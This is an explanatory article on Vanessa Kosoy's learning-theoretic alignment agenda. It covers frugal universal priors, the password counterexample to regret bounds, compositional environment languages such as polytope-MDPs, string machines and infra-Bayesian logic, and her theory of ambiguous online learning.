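# Vanessa Kosoy on learnable hypothesis classes, compositional languages and deep learning theory

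## Which hypothesis classes can be learned efficiently, and why Kosoy asks

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. In her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn models of the world and use them to plan. The programme draws mainly on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. Kosoy leads research at CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), directs AI research at the organisation ALTER and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa. She previously worked in the software industry, mostly on computer vision.

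A learner must consider enough possible worlds to include the real one, but if it considers too many, it may need more data or computing time than anyone has. Much of the agenda concerns this trade-off. Kosoy wants to know which sets of possibilities are rich enough to describe reality and can still be learned efficiently.

### Terms from learning theory

A hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world, or of a data source, from which a learner tries to pick a good one. For a bent coin, the class might contain nine hypotheses: heads comes up 10% of the time, 20%, and so on up to 90%. A prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data come in, say one ninth to each, or more to 50% if most coins are fair. Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Telling a 50% coin from a 60% coin with 95% confidence takes a few hundred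 tosses.

Computational complexity describes how the computing time a task needs grows with the task's size. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size n, such as n^2, and consider it impractical for large n if the time grows like 2^n. A problem can require little data but a lot of computation. Suppose each example is a row of 100 bits with a label, and the label records whether the number of ones in some secret subset of the positions is odd or even. There are 2^100 subsets, about 10^30. Even if one label in ten is wrong at random, a few hundred examples contain enough information to identify the right subset. No published method finds this subset efficiently, and cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient method exists.

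The standard model of the environment for a learner that acts is the Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states with actions that change the state at random and yield rewards. A robot vacuum cleaner in a three-room flat gives an MDP with 24 states, since the robot can be in any of three rooms and each room can be clean or dirty. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. If one slot machine pays a euro on 60% of pulls and another on 40%, a gambler who pulls the worse one 50 times before settling on the better has an expected regret of 50 × 0.2 = 10 euros. Theorists look for upper limits on regret, called regret bounds, that grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

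### Between AIXI and small decision processes

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it observes. Its prior is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^-L, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. AIXI updates these weights as observations arrive and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

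The class covers every computable world. The prior also has a strong guarantee for pure prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that on any computable, deterministic sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions never exceeds a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it.

No computer can run AIXI, however. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Will Petillo that the difficulty lies in the individual hypotheses, since having a large number of them need not be a problem. An MDP with ten states and two actions allows 10^20 different tables of deterministic transitions, but each table has only 20 entries, which a learner can fill in separately. But in the Solomonoff prior, a single hypothesis can take arbitrarily long to run. Some programs never halt, and no general procedure can determine which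 ones.

Limiting the running time of the programs, or penalizing slow ones as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, typically yields agents that are computable but still intractable, according to Kosoy. Part of the reason is that a short, fast program can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. Exact Bayesian updating over short, fast programs would have to tell the two apart. Approximation raises another problem. Solomonoff priors built on different programming languages come to agree as data accumulate, which is the usual defence against the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argued that this defence fails for computable approximations because they need not converge.

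MDPs with a small number of states are at the other extreme, and efficient algorithms for them approach the best performance that the prior allows. Theorists have extended these results to somewhat richer models, such as MDPs that a modest number of linear features can summarize. Kosoy lists three shortcomings of the whole family. The most serious for her purpose is that these models aren't expressive enough. Thirty lamps that can each be on or off have 2^30 joint states, more than a billion, and for a generic MDP both the time to plan and the data needed to learn grow with the number of states. The priors also usually don't favor simpler hypotheses, as Occam's razor would.

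The remaining shortcoming is that the theory has to exclude traps, which are transitions that nothing can undo, even though real life contains them. Suppose that in one world action A leads to permanent bliss and action B to permanent misery, and that in another world the reverse is true. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess, and later learning cannot undo a wrong guess, so no useful regret bound can cover both worlds. Allowing traps also makes the planning problem NP-hard to approximate, even with a handful of deterministic hypotheses, and computer scientists take this to mean that no efficient algorithm exists.

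Kosoy's name for what is missing is a frugal universal prior. It would have these properties:

1. Hypotheses with simpler descriptions get higher probability.
2. The class is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can feasibly find a policy that is close to optimal. Kosoy's suggested test of feasibility is time polynomial in the length of the history and in the description length of the hypothesis.
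4. With traps assumed away, a feasible algorithm learns the class with a good regret bound. Here the suggested test is time polynomial in the length of the history.

Kosoy thinks the last requirement is probably strictly stronger than the one before it, since an agent that cannot plan in a known world is unlikely to do well in an unknown one. AIXI's prior meets the first two requirements, and small MDPs meet the last two. The list doesn't define a "good" regret bound, and the natural definition is impossible to satisfy.

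### The password game

The natural answer is that regret should depend on how much there is to learn. As a precedent, Kosoy cites Russo and Van Roy, who showed that for bandits (problems like the slot machines, with no state to keep track of) regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of the information the learner lacks. For an MDP, one would then hope for a ceiling on regret that grows more slowly than time and is polynomial in the environment's description length and its diameter, which is roughly the number of steps an informed agent needs to get from any state to any other.

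Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal with a password of n bits. The agent types one bit at a time. After n bits, the terminal opens if the password is right. Otherwise it clears and the agent starts again. Once open, the terminal stays open until the agent chooses to lock it. The agent earns one point per step while the terminal is open and nothing otherwise. There are no traps, since a failed attempt only wastes time.

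If n = 20, the description of this environment consists of some fixed code for the terminal plus the 20 bits of the password. The diameter is at most about 40 steps, because the agent may have to finish the attempt in progress before typing the right password. The description length and the diameter are both small, and both grow in proportion to n. But there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible passwords, and a partly correct entry gives no hint, so the agent may need about a million attempts. On average it needs half that, which at 20 keystrokes each is more than ten million steps. An agent that knew the password would have been collecting points since step 20. Going to 40 bits roughly doubles the description length and the diameter, but raises the number of possible passwords to about 1.1 trillion.

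In 2^n steps the agent has time for only 2^n/n attempts, so if the password is long, it has almost certainly not guessed it, and its regret is close to the full 2^n. A regret bound that is polynomial in n and grows with, say, the square root of elapsed time would be far lower than that, so no algorithm can meet it, however much computing power it has.

The prediction guarantee for the Solomonoff prior covers an easier case, such as a predictor that watches someone type the same password repeatedly. The predictor sees every bit and soon stops making mistakes. The agent at the terminal has to produce all n bits itself, and a failed attempt rules out only one candidate. Description length is therefore a good measure of difficulty when the agent can observe the information, but a poor one when it has to search for it.

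Kosoy blames the form of the guarantee, since the agent is doing as well as any agent could. Her proposed fix starts from the choice of what counts as a hypothesis. If each password is a separate hypothesis, the benchmark is an agent that knows the password, and every learner has high regret. Suppose instead that "a terminal with a random password" is a single hypothesis. The benchmark then doesn't know the password either, and the best possible learner has no regret. The learner behaves the same way in both cases. But taken to the limit, the second convention makes the guarantee empty, because one can average any prior into a single hypothesis that leaves nothing to learn. A useful guarantee therefore needs a rule for which information an agent should learn and which it may treat as chance.

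For this, Kosoy borrows the notion of sophistication from algorithmic statistics. The full description x of an environment can be split into a program P, which must halt on every input, and an input y on which P outputs x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest P among the splits whose total length is within a small margin of the shortest possible description of x. It can be read as the amount of structured information in x, with the remaining information being random. For the terminal, P is the code for "a terminal that opens on a given string" and y is the password. The hoped-for regret bound would let the loss grow exponentially with the random part, so that 20 random bits could take a million attempts, but would require the agent to learn the structured part quickly.

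Kosoy proposes the bound as something to hope for, without proving it, and notes that the margin may need to be chosen carefully. Sophistication, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable, so a usable version would need a time-limited counterpart. She has since offered a bolder conjecture that, with the right counterpart, an efficient algorithm might achieve a bound of this kind for a time-limited Solomonoff prior. The seed of a pseudorandom sequence is structureless information that can be found only by search, much like a password, and under the repaired definition the agent would not have to find it quickly.

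Kosoy points out that this difficulty arises even without the space of all programs, in regular decision processes with few states. In such a process, the next observation and reward may depend on the entire past, but only through the state of a finite machine that reads the history. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid two cells wide, with an enemy in each column. Each enemy prefers one of the two cells, and the preferences change every time the agent runs into an enemy. The agent can see its position, and the only other thing it must track is which set of preferences is in force, but it has to discover that this matters.

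Ronca and De Giacomo proved that an agent can find a near-optimal policy for such processes in polynomial time. Their algorithm explores with random actions, infers a probabilistic automaton from the resulting data, converts the automaton into an MDP and solves it. The time is polynomial in several parameters, including the inverse of what they call reachability. Reachability is the smallest probability with which random actions lead to any given reachable state of the machine within as many steps as the machine has states. It is one half in the grid. A machine for the 20-bit terminal needs only about 40 states, to record how many bits the agent has typed and whether they have all been right so far, but random typing reaches the open state with a probability of roughly one in a million. The theorem still holds, but one parameter in its time bound is roughly a million.

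Ronca and De Giacomo avoid the password problem by using a separate parameter to account for its difficulty. They also proved that all of their parameters are unavoidable for any algorithm, provided that the odd-or-even problem with noisy labels is as hard as cryptographers assume. Kosoy considers their condition "clearly insufficiently general" but an interesting place to start. One reason to want a more general condition is that people learn to write computer programs, even though random keystrokes will practically never produce a working one.

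### The argument from alignment

A reader of the announcement of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy's paper on prediction with partial models, asked why someone trying to align very powerful AI should care about it. Kosoy replied in 2025 with a short argument in which some steps are stronger than others.

Kosoy's question starts from whether an AI system can be trusted. The system learns its goal or behaviour from finite training data, then acts in situations that those data did not contain. Kosoy argues that knowing whether it has inferred the intended goal requires a generalization guarantee, a theorem that bounds how badly a learner can do on unseen data under stated assumptions. The worry that a system will fail outside its training data is widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases a research area on it, and AISI's *Learning Theory* gives the example of a model that does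 well on its training loss but acts unsafely in a different setting.

Someone who shares the worry might still prefer to test systems widely and rely on the trend rather than prove theorems. Kosoy answers, in the interview with Petillo, that a trend without a theory behind it can break without warning when behaviour enters a new regime or developers switch to different algorithms. That is a good reason to want a theory, but a weaker reason to think that only a theorem will do. A theorem's guarantee also holds only if its assumptions do. Kosoy grants this, noting that a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses a birthday as the password. Readers who reviewed *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also differed on priorities. One suggested that automated alignment researchers should work on exactly these problems, and another thought safety work in the setting of AIXI overrated compared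 with agendas that rely on automating research.

A formal definition of "aligned to human values" needs a formal account of what a given person values. Behaviour alone does not settle this, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy thinks it likely that a person's values are "something akin to" the utility function for which that person has a certain kind of powerful performance guarantee. Roughly, a person's values would be the goals they are reliably good at pursuing across many possible circumstances. Kosoy thinks such guarantees would probably be a form or an extension of generalization guarantees. No theorem or worked-out definition supports this idea yet.

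If both links hold, alignment research needs to know which strong guarantees an efficient learner can satisfy. Kosoy adds that deep learning algorithms probably already satisfy some of them, though nobody knows how to state them.

The last link is an explicit conjecture that the key missing ingredient is compositionality, the way people describe complicated things as combinations of simpler parts. If each of the thirty lamps works independently, for example, thirty descriptions with two states each replace a table with a billion entries. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding proposal for CORAL, sets the goal of explaining how learners can exploit such regularities to improve both sample complexity and computational complexity exponentially. Independent lamps are an easy case, but Kosoy conjectures that some forms of compositionality are both general enough to hold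 across the real world and strong enough to make learning efficient. Her support for this is partly intuition, since compositional thinking is everywhere, and partly what she calls "some success" in control theory, where the agent already knows its environment and only has to plan. For learning itself, she started with what she considered a relatively easy problem, predicting deterministic sequences in the realizable case, where the truth is one of the learner's hypotheses. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) develops the resulting theory.

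## Three proposed languages for describing structured environments

Adding one lamp to the thirty doubles the table of a generic MDP and any policy that lists an action for each state, but it adds only one entry to a description that goes lamp by lamp. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes from this kind of growth that any realistic learner has to exploit structure in its environment, such as parts that sit in different places or processes that run at different speeds. Kosoy wants to describe that structure in a compositional language, a formal language that describes complex models by combining simpler ones with a fixed set of operations. She calls such a language frugal if a computer can plan with its hypotheses, and ideally learn them, in feasible time.

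An environment can have a short description and still be hard to plan in. Suppose an agent can flip one lamp at a time and earns a point on every step on which the lamps satisfy a list of conditions, such as "lamp 3 is on, or lamp 8 is off, or lamp 20 is on". This environment can be described on a page, and nothing in it is irreversible. But to plan well, the agent has to find a setting that meets all the conditions at once. This is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of an NP-hard problem. A frugal language therefore has to restrict how parts can interact.

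Adding a time limit to ordinary programs doesn't achieve this. A program can simulate the lamp puzzle in a fraction of a second, so a limit tight enough to exclude a puzzle with three hundred lamps would also exclude a world of a million independent lamps, where planning is trivial. Kosoy guesses that such limits work badly because they are "extraneous to the compositional properties of the language". A program's running time can't be used to tell how its parts fit together, which is what a planner could exploit. Her later conjecture about the time-limited Solomonoff prior counts against this guess, since, if true, it would make time-limited programs learnable.

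### Compositional polytope-MDPs

Compositional polytope-MDPs, described in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a long page of research notes, are Kosoy's attempt to turn two observations about everyday planning into a language. The first is that someone can plan next month's exercise and next month's research more or less separately. The second is that someone booking a trip to Paris has to think about hotels, the airline's website and the next key to press, but not yet about the escalator at the airport.

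A polytope is a region with flat faces, like a polygon or a cube, in any number of dimensions. Polytopes are useful here because linear programming can efficiently find the point of a polytope where a linear quantity is largest. In a small MDP, the agent's behavior can be described by the share of time it spends, in the long run, on each combination of state and action, instead of by a policy. The shares are never negative and add up to one, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so they define a polytope. The average reward is also linear in the shares, so planning becomes a linear program.

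The building blocks of the language are small MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Each has inputs, which are polytopes of available actions, and one output, the polytope of long-run shares. With two actions, for example, the input is a line segment that runs from "always the first" to "always the second", with random mixtures in between. Transition probabilities have to change linearly along it. Two operations combine the blocks:

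- Union places two environments side by side, with no influence on each other. They are asynchronous: only one moves at a time, and almost any rule may decide which, provided that it switches often enough.
- Time hierarchy inserts a fast environment into each input of a slow one. The long-run behaviour of the fast environment then serves as the action in the slow one. A linear map translates between them, and some fast behaviour must correspond to every slow action.

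In a hypothetical greenhouse, the soil is either moist or dry and can change once a day. A controller can switch the pump on or off every minute. Moist soil dries out with probability 0.2 per day, and dry soil becomes moist with probability 0.8*p*, where *p* is the share of the day that the pump ran. A moist day earns 10 euros, and a full day of pumping costs 5.

On the fast time scale, the controller can achieve any *p* between 0 and 1, at a cost of 5*p* euros. The slow plan depends on no other information about the pump. In the long run, the soil must become moist as often as it dries out, so each moist day requires 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of a day of pumping on dry soil. This costs 1.25 euros, leaving 8.75 euros per moist day. Pumping on moist soil only adds to the cost. Pumping all day whenever the soil is dry keeps it moist on 80% of days, the highest share possible, and earns an average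 of 7 euros a day.

We can add a second greenhouse that differs only in its crop, which earns 1 euro per moist day. Each moist day there makes a net loss of 0.25 euros, so the best plan for it never runs the pump. Each greenhouse has four joint states of soil and pump, and the union has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, where the factor of two records which part moves next. The planner solves the pump problem and the two soil problems and adds the results, without listing the joint states. Thirty such greenhouses would have 2^89 joint states, about 6 × 10^26, but only thirty soil problems.

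The example also illustrates Kosoy's claim that the time hierarchy formalizes instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing only as a means to something else. Running a pump earns nothing in itself, but in the first greenhouse the slow plan sets *p* = 1 on dry days, and this becomes the target for the minute-by-minute controller. The same calculation sets no such target for the same pump in the second greenhouse.

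In general, the planner works out how the best fast reward depends on the slow action and includes the result in the slow reward. This dependence could be a curve with kinks, but Kosoy's definition requires it to be linear, like the cost 5*p*, so that the slow problem remains a linear program. She states that the planner can then find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length, even when the number of joint states is exponential.

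Her note sketches the construction without a full proof, and the result applies in the limit where the time scales are far apart. The greenhouse has 1,440 pump decisions per change of soil, but if the soil could change every few minutes, the share *p* would no longer summarize what the pump had done. The union operation also lets processes on the same time scale affect each other only through a slower process above them, so two pumps that draw on a tank too small for both would need a joint table.

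Time scales matter in mainstream reinforcement learning for a related reason. Value iteration, a standard planning method, sweeps through the states repeatedly to improve its estimates. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, 22 sweeps reduce the error tenfold. If it loses 0.1%, as it might for an agent that decides every hour but cares about next month, this takes about 2,300 sweeps. *Faster Reinforcement Learning by Freezing Slow States* (2023) addresses this slowdown for problems such as inventory control, where some variables change much more slowly than others. It holds the slow variables fixed while planning for the fast ones. In Kosoy's language, separating time scales is an operation that a description can use at as many levels as needed.

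All of this assumes that the agent knows its environment. A learner would have to discover which readings belong to which greenhouse, which of them change slowly, and the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. In 2023, Kosoy still listed regret bounds for these environments as future work, first for learners with unlimited computing time and then for efficient ones. The language also didn't yet describe how states appear in the agent's observations.

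### String machines and learning by query

String machines allow more intricate connections between parts. A string diagram is a drawing of boxes joined by wires, in which each box stands for a process and each wire for the kind of thing that passes between processes. String diagrams come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. Joining boxes end to end or placing them side by side gives a new diagram, which determines what the combined process does.

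An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads symbols one at a time, and a transducer also writes symbols. One step of a transducer can be drawn as a box with two incoming wires, for the current state and the symbol it reads, and two outgoing wires, for the next state and the symbol it writes. Building this box from smaller boxes wired together can give the state a structure. If the boxes' outputs can also be random, and the incoming symbols stand for actions and the outgoing ones for observations and rewards, the diagram describes an MDP.

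For example, a machine could be a chain of thirty identical cells that hold one bit each. At every step, each cell passes its bit to the next, so the machine outputs the bit it read thirty steps earlier. The diagram has thirty boxes, but an ordinary automaton for the same job needs 2^30 states, because any two different contents of the chain eventually lead to different outputs.

One version of string machines can express every Turing machine, and so every program, which brings back the problem with AIXI. Kosoy says there are natural ways to "throttle" the language by limiting which diagrams it permits. One possible way is to limit the number of levels of a construction she calls a meta-vertex. Unlike a time limit, this kind of limit concerns how parts fit together. It is hard to know where to set it, because boxes for simple logical operations are enough to build pseudorandom functions.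 These functions have short descriptions, but on standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient learner can predict their outputs, even if it chooses its own test inputs. Kosoy wants to know which complexity classes the different versions correspond to, and has since linked to an "initial foray" that uses filtered string machines.

Efficient algorithms exist for learning ordinary automata if the learner can make two kinds of query. It can run the unknown automaton on an input of its choice, and it can propose an automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receive an input on which the two differ.

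Suppose the hidden machine reads zeros and ones and answers yes if the number of ones is divisible by three. After a few runs, the learner knows the answer is yes for the empty input and no for 1 and 11. It proposes a machine with two states that answers yes until it reads a one and no from then on. The counterexample is 111, where the correct answer is yes. The learner can now tell that 1 and 11 lead to different states, because adding a one gives no after 1 and yes after 11. It adds a third state, and its next proposal is correct. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most *n* proposals for a machine with *n* states.

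Kosoy wants to use this method for agents that can run programs and form beliefs about what other programs would output. Running a program is the first kind of query. The agent can find its own counterexamples by predicting outputs with its current hypothesis until it makes a mistake. The number of mistakes is then polynomial in the number of states.

For the chain of cells, that means polynomial in a billion. A learner with unlimited computing time could do far better. If the diagram takes 300 bits to write down, the learner can predict by majority vote among all descriptions of that length that fit the data so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 300 mistakes. But it would have to consult up to 2^300 descriptions. The data are therefore sufficient, but Kosoy lists learning in computing time that scales with the length of the description as an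 open problem. The more general string machines aren't automata, so the existing algorithms don't apply to them.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

A gardener may know that a full day of pumping makes dry soil moist with a probability of at least 0.7, but not how the weather affects the exact probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is designed for such cases. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. If everything else in the first greenhouse stayed the same, pumping on dry days would guarantee an average of about 6.67 euros a day, as long as the probability never fell below 0.7.

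Infra-Bayesian logic combines symbolic logic with probability to write such hypotheses as formulas. Roughly, each formula stands for a set of distributions. "A and B" stands for the distributions that belong to both sets, and "A or B" stands for the smallest set that contains both sets and all mixtures of their members. One formula follows from another if its set contains the other's. A description of an environment uses a symbol for the initial state and, for each action, a symbol that assigns to every state a set of distributions over next states. Axioms then narrow these sets as far as the available knowledge allows, and a prior can favour shorter lists of axioms. Kosoy would allow abbreviations in the axioms, which can be exponentially longer without them.

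The most expressive version is a higher-order logic, in which "and" is an operation on predicates inside the language. Kosoy's semantics requires every such operation to be continuous, so that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. "And" is not continuous on infinite spaces. For example, "the temperature is exactly 20 degrees" and "the temperature is exactly 20.001 degrees" contradict each other, and they still would if the difference were a million times smaller, but not if it were zero. "For all" has the same problem. Kosoy thinks both can probably be fixed. A first-order version has a complete semantics because its "and" only joins formulas and doesn't have to be an operation inside the model, but she finds it less natural for describing environments.

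A repaired logic might still be far from frugal. Kosoy's best guess for the higher-order version is that a computer could eventually detect when a conclusion doesn't follow from a theory, but might search forever when it does. She is more hopeful about a simple version without quantifiers, in which linear equations define the sets of distributions. She conjectures that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a theory in this logic is consistent, a task that is NP-hard in classical logic.

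As evidence, she considers a similar logic in which formulas stand for subspaces of a vector space, such as lines and planes through the origin. The dimensions of "A and B" and "A or B" always add up to the dimension of A plus the dimension of B. Her proposed test uses linear programming to check whether any numbers satisfy all these equations and some obvious inequalities. She acknowledges that she can't fully prove that a theory is consistent if it passes the test.

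No proof is possible for real vector spaces. Statements about subspaces can encode equations between matrices, including XY − YX = I, where I is the identity matrix. No real matrices of finite size satisfy this equation, because the diagonal entries on the left always add to zero. Solutions do exist over some finite number systems, and the dimensions of the corresponding subspaces pass the test, so the test accepts a theory that has no real model. Kosoy's conjecture about sets of distributions might still be true, but this evidence no longer supports it.

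### How the proposals compare

| Language | Expressiveness | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional polytope-MDPs | Independent parts and well-separated time scales, without traps | Polynomial in description length, if rewards meet a linearity condition | Regret bounds still to be proved in 2023 |
| String machines | From finite automata to all programs, depending on the throttle | Algorithms still to be developed in 2023 | Efficient in the number of states for ordinary automata; open in terms of description length |
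| Infra-Bayesian logic | Partly specified environments; higher-order semantics incomplete | Open | Open |

Only the most restrictive language has an efficient planning algorithm, and none of the three yet meets all the requirements for a frugal universal prior. Kosoy thinks the right answer may combine several of them. One of her notes starts to do this with a diagram notation in which each box assigns a set of distributions to its inputs. The diagram represents every joint distribution compatible with all the boxes.

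Researchers outside Kosoy's programme have also applied category theory to reinforcement learning. In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025) treat MDPs as models of tasks and study the category they form, to find the minimal assumptions under which composition works reliably. They combine tasks through pushouts, which glue two objects together along a shared part. For example, suppose a robot has an MDP with 50 states for fetching a cup from the kitchen and another with 40 for carrying it from the kitchen door to the table. If the two share only the state at the door, the combined MDP has 89 states.

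Gluing processes together adds their numbers of states, whereas placing independent processes side by side multiplies them. Pushouts therefore suit tasks that follow one another or overlap, but don't by themselves solve the problem of the thirty lamps. The paper emphasizes modular, interpretable and safe task specifications, while Kosoy wants a class of hypotheses broad enough for an agent to learn about the world in general.

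Kosoy's proposals still lack full write-ups. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), she named compositional control theory, string machines and generalized string diagrams for sets of distributions as likely projects. Participants would typically have written up an existing idea in more detail or more rigorously, and perhaps proved some basic results. The programme did not go ahead that year because it lacked funding.

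## Ambiguous online learning: a theory of partial models

A learner can build its model of an environment one part at a time, for example by modeling the pump first, then the soil, then the weather. Until the learner adds the last part, its model describes only some of the environment. To study this kind of learning, Kosoy first had to define a partial model and what it means to learn one. She called *Ambiguous Online Learning* her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory". She released it as a preprint in June 2025 and published it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026.

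Infra-Bayesianism already has partial models, since a set of probability distributions can leave a question open. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can predict objects with fixed probabilities but can only narrow people's behaviour down to a set of distributions. They measure regret against the highest reward that the true model guarantees in the worst case.

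With this measure, what an agent has to learn depends on its reward. Suppose a partial model covers only the second greenhouse, where pumping makes dry soil moist with probability at least 0.7. An agent that earns money only from the first crop can ignore this model forever without regret, because the model guarantees nothing about that crop. If the second crop starts to earn money, the model becomes worth learning. Kosoy's intuition is that building a model from parts shouldn't depend so strongly on the reward, so she looked for a definition that involves only prediction.

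### The prediction game

The game has a set of instances, which are the situations that call for a prediction, and a finite set of labels, which are the possible outcomes. A hypothesis *h* assigns to each instance *x* a set *h*(*x*) of permitted labels. One hypothesis in the class, *h\**, is true. Each of the *N* rounds goes as follows:

1. An adversary picks an instance *x* and shows it to the learner.
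2. The learner predicts a set *α* of labels.
3. The adversary reveals one label *y*, which must belong to *h\**(*x*).

The prediction *α* is correct if *y* ∈ *α* ⊆ *h\**(*x*). If *α* excludes the observed label *y*, the learner has made an overconfidence mistake. If *α* includes a label outside *h\**(*x*), the set of labels the true hypothesis allows, the learner has made an underconfidence mistake.

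One of Kosoy's examples is the syntax of a programming language. The instance is the text so far and the label is the next character. If a Python file starts with "2=", the next character has to be another "=". After "2==" it could be a 3 or an x, but not a #. Kosoy objects to assigning probabilities to these characters instead, because the meaning of such probabilities is unclear when the process that generates the data keeps changing, and because they may be much harder to learn than the set of permitted characters.

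For a smaller example, suppose a gardener runs a new pump every night and finds the soil dry, moist or flooded in the morning. A weak pump can leave the soil dry or moist, and a strong one can leave it moist or flooded. The pump is weak, and the soil is moist every morning for a thousand days. A learner that predicts all three labels each day makes a thousand underconfidence mistakes, since a weak pump never floods the soil. The observations don't reveal any of these mistakes, because the observed label is always in the predicted set.

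A learner that predicts only "moist" makes no mistakes in those thousand days. If the soil is dry one morning, the learner makes one overconfidence mistake, infers that the pump is weak, and predicts "dry or moist" from then on. The game can't require the learner to find the whole permitted set from the start, because the adversary may never show some of the permitted labels.

The same strategy works for any finite class. The learner includes a label only if every hypothesis that fits the data so far permits it. It never makes an underconfidence mistake, and every overconfidence mistake rules out at least one hypothesis, so with *k* hypotheses it makes at most *k* − 1 mistakes. This bound is far worse than the one for majority vote in ordinary prediction, which makes at most 300 mistakes with 2^300 hypotheses. Majority vote doesn't give the same guarantee here, because a learner that includes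 a label when most hypotheses permit it may be wrong every time without finding out.

### Apple tasting

Theorists had already studied this kind of one-sided feedback in a game called apple tasting, where the learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, compare this to a spam filter, whose users often don't check the messages it classified as spam.

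Kosoy translates apple tasting into her own game. The label "good" is always permitted, and "rotten" is permitted only for rotten apples. Tasting becomes predicting only "good", which the adversary can refute by showing "rotten". Discarding becomes predicting "good or rotten". If the apple was good, this is an underconfidence mistake, but the learner can't tell, because it sees only the label "good", which can also appear with a rotten apple. Kosoy proved that the best deterministic learner makes exactly the same number of mistakes in both games.

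### Littlestone dimension and its ambiguous counterpart

In ordinary online prediction, each instance has one correct label, which the learner sees after each round. For example, the label might record whether a number is at least as large as a hidden threshold between 1 and 8. An adversary can ask about 4 and call the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. Four thresholds still fit, so the adversary can repeat this to leave two and then one, forcing three mistakes in all.

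A tree can represent this strategy. Each fork is marked with an instance, and its two branches with different labels. The labels along every path from top to bottom agree with some hypothesis. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind, which is 3 for the eight thresholds. Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that an optimal deterministic learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. If the class has trees of every depth, as it does when the threshold can be any whole number, the adversary can force a mistake in every round. Over *N* rounds, the worst-case number of mistakes therefore either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *N*.

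Multivalued hypotheses also have a Littlestone dimension, if each set of permitted labels counts as a single label. It measures the difficulty of an easier game, in which the adversary reveals the whole permitted set after each round. For the actual game, Kosoy defines an ambiguous shattered tree:

- Each fork carries an instance and can have any number of branches, each with a different label. One branch at each fork is marked.
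- Each endpoint carries a hypothesis that permits all the labels on the path leading to it.
- An unmarked branch counts towards every endpoint below it. A marked branch counts towards an endpoint only if the hypothesis there forbids the label of some other branch at the same fork.

The rank of the tree is the smallest number of branches that count towards any endpoint. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension is the largest rank among all such trees, or infinity if there is no largest one.

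The adversary uses the tree to choose which labels to reveal. If the learner's prediction leaves out the label of some branch at a fork, the adversary reveals that label, and the learner makes an overconfidence mistake. If the prediction includes all the labels at the fork, the adversary follows the marked branch. The prediction is then an underconfidence mistake if the hypothesis at the end of the path forbids one of the other labels.

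For the pump, a tree with one fork shows that the ambiguous dimension is at least 1. The unmarked branch "dry" leads to the weak pump, and the marked branch "moist" leads to the strong one. If the learner leaves out "dry" or "moist", the adversary reveals the missing label. If it includes both, the adversary reveals "moist" and the pump turns out to be strong, so "dry" was forbidden. The learner makes a mistake either way. The dimension can't be higher than 1, because the cautious strategy makes at most one mistake with two hypotheses.

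Kosoy proved that, for trees with at most *N* levels, the largest rank equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in *N* rounds. The optimal algorithm picks the prediction with the best worst case over all the labels that might follow. Unlike Littlestone's algorithm, it needs a separate count of past mistakes for each surviving hypothesis, because whether an earlier prediction was underconfident depends on which hypothesis is true.

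### Three growth rates

Over *N* rounds, every class falls into one of the following cases, up to logarithmic factors.

| Example class | Littlestone dimension | Ambiguous dimension | Mistakes of the best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rotten apple among infinitely many good ones | 1 | 1 | At most 1 |
| One good apple among infinitely many rotten ones | 1 | Infinite | About √*N* |
| Any nonempty set of labels permitted at each of infinitely many instances | Infinite | Infinite | *N* |

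The ambiguous dimension is never smaller than the ordinary one, so no class has an infinite Littlestone dimension and a finite ambiguous one.

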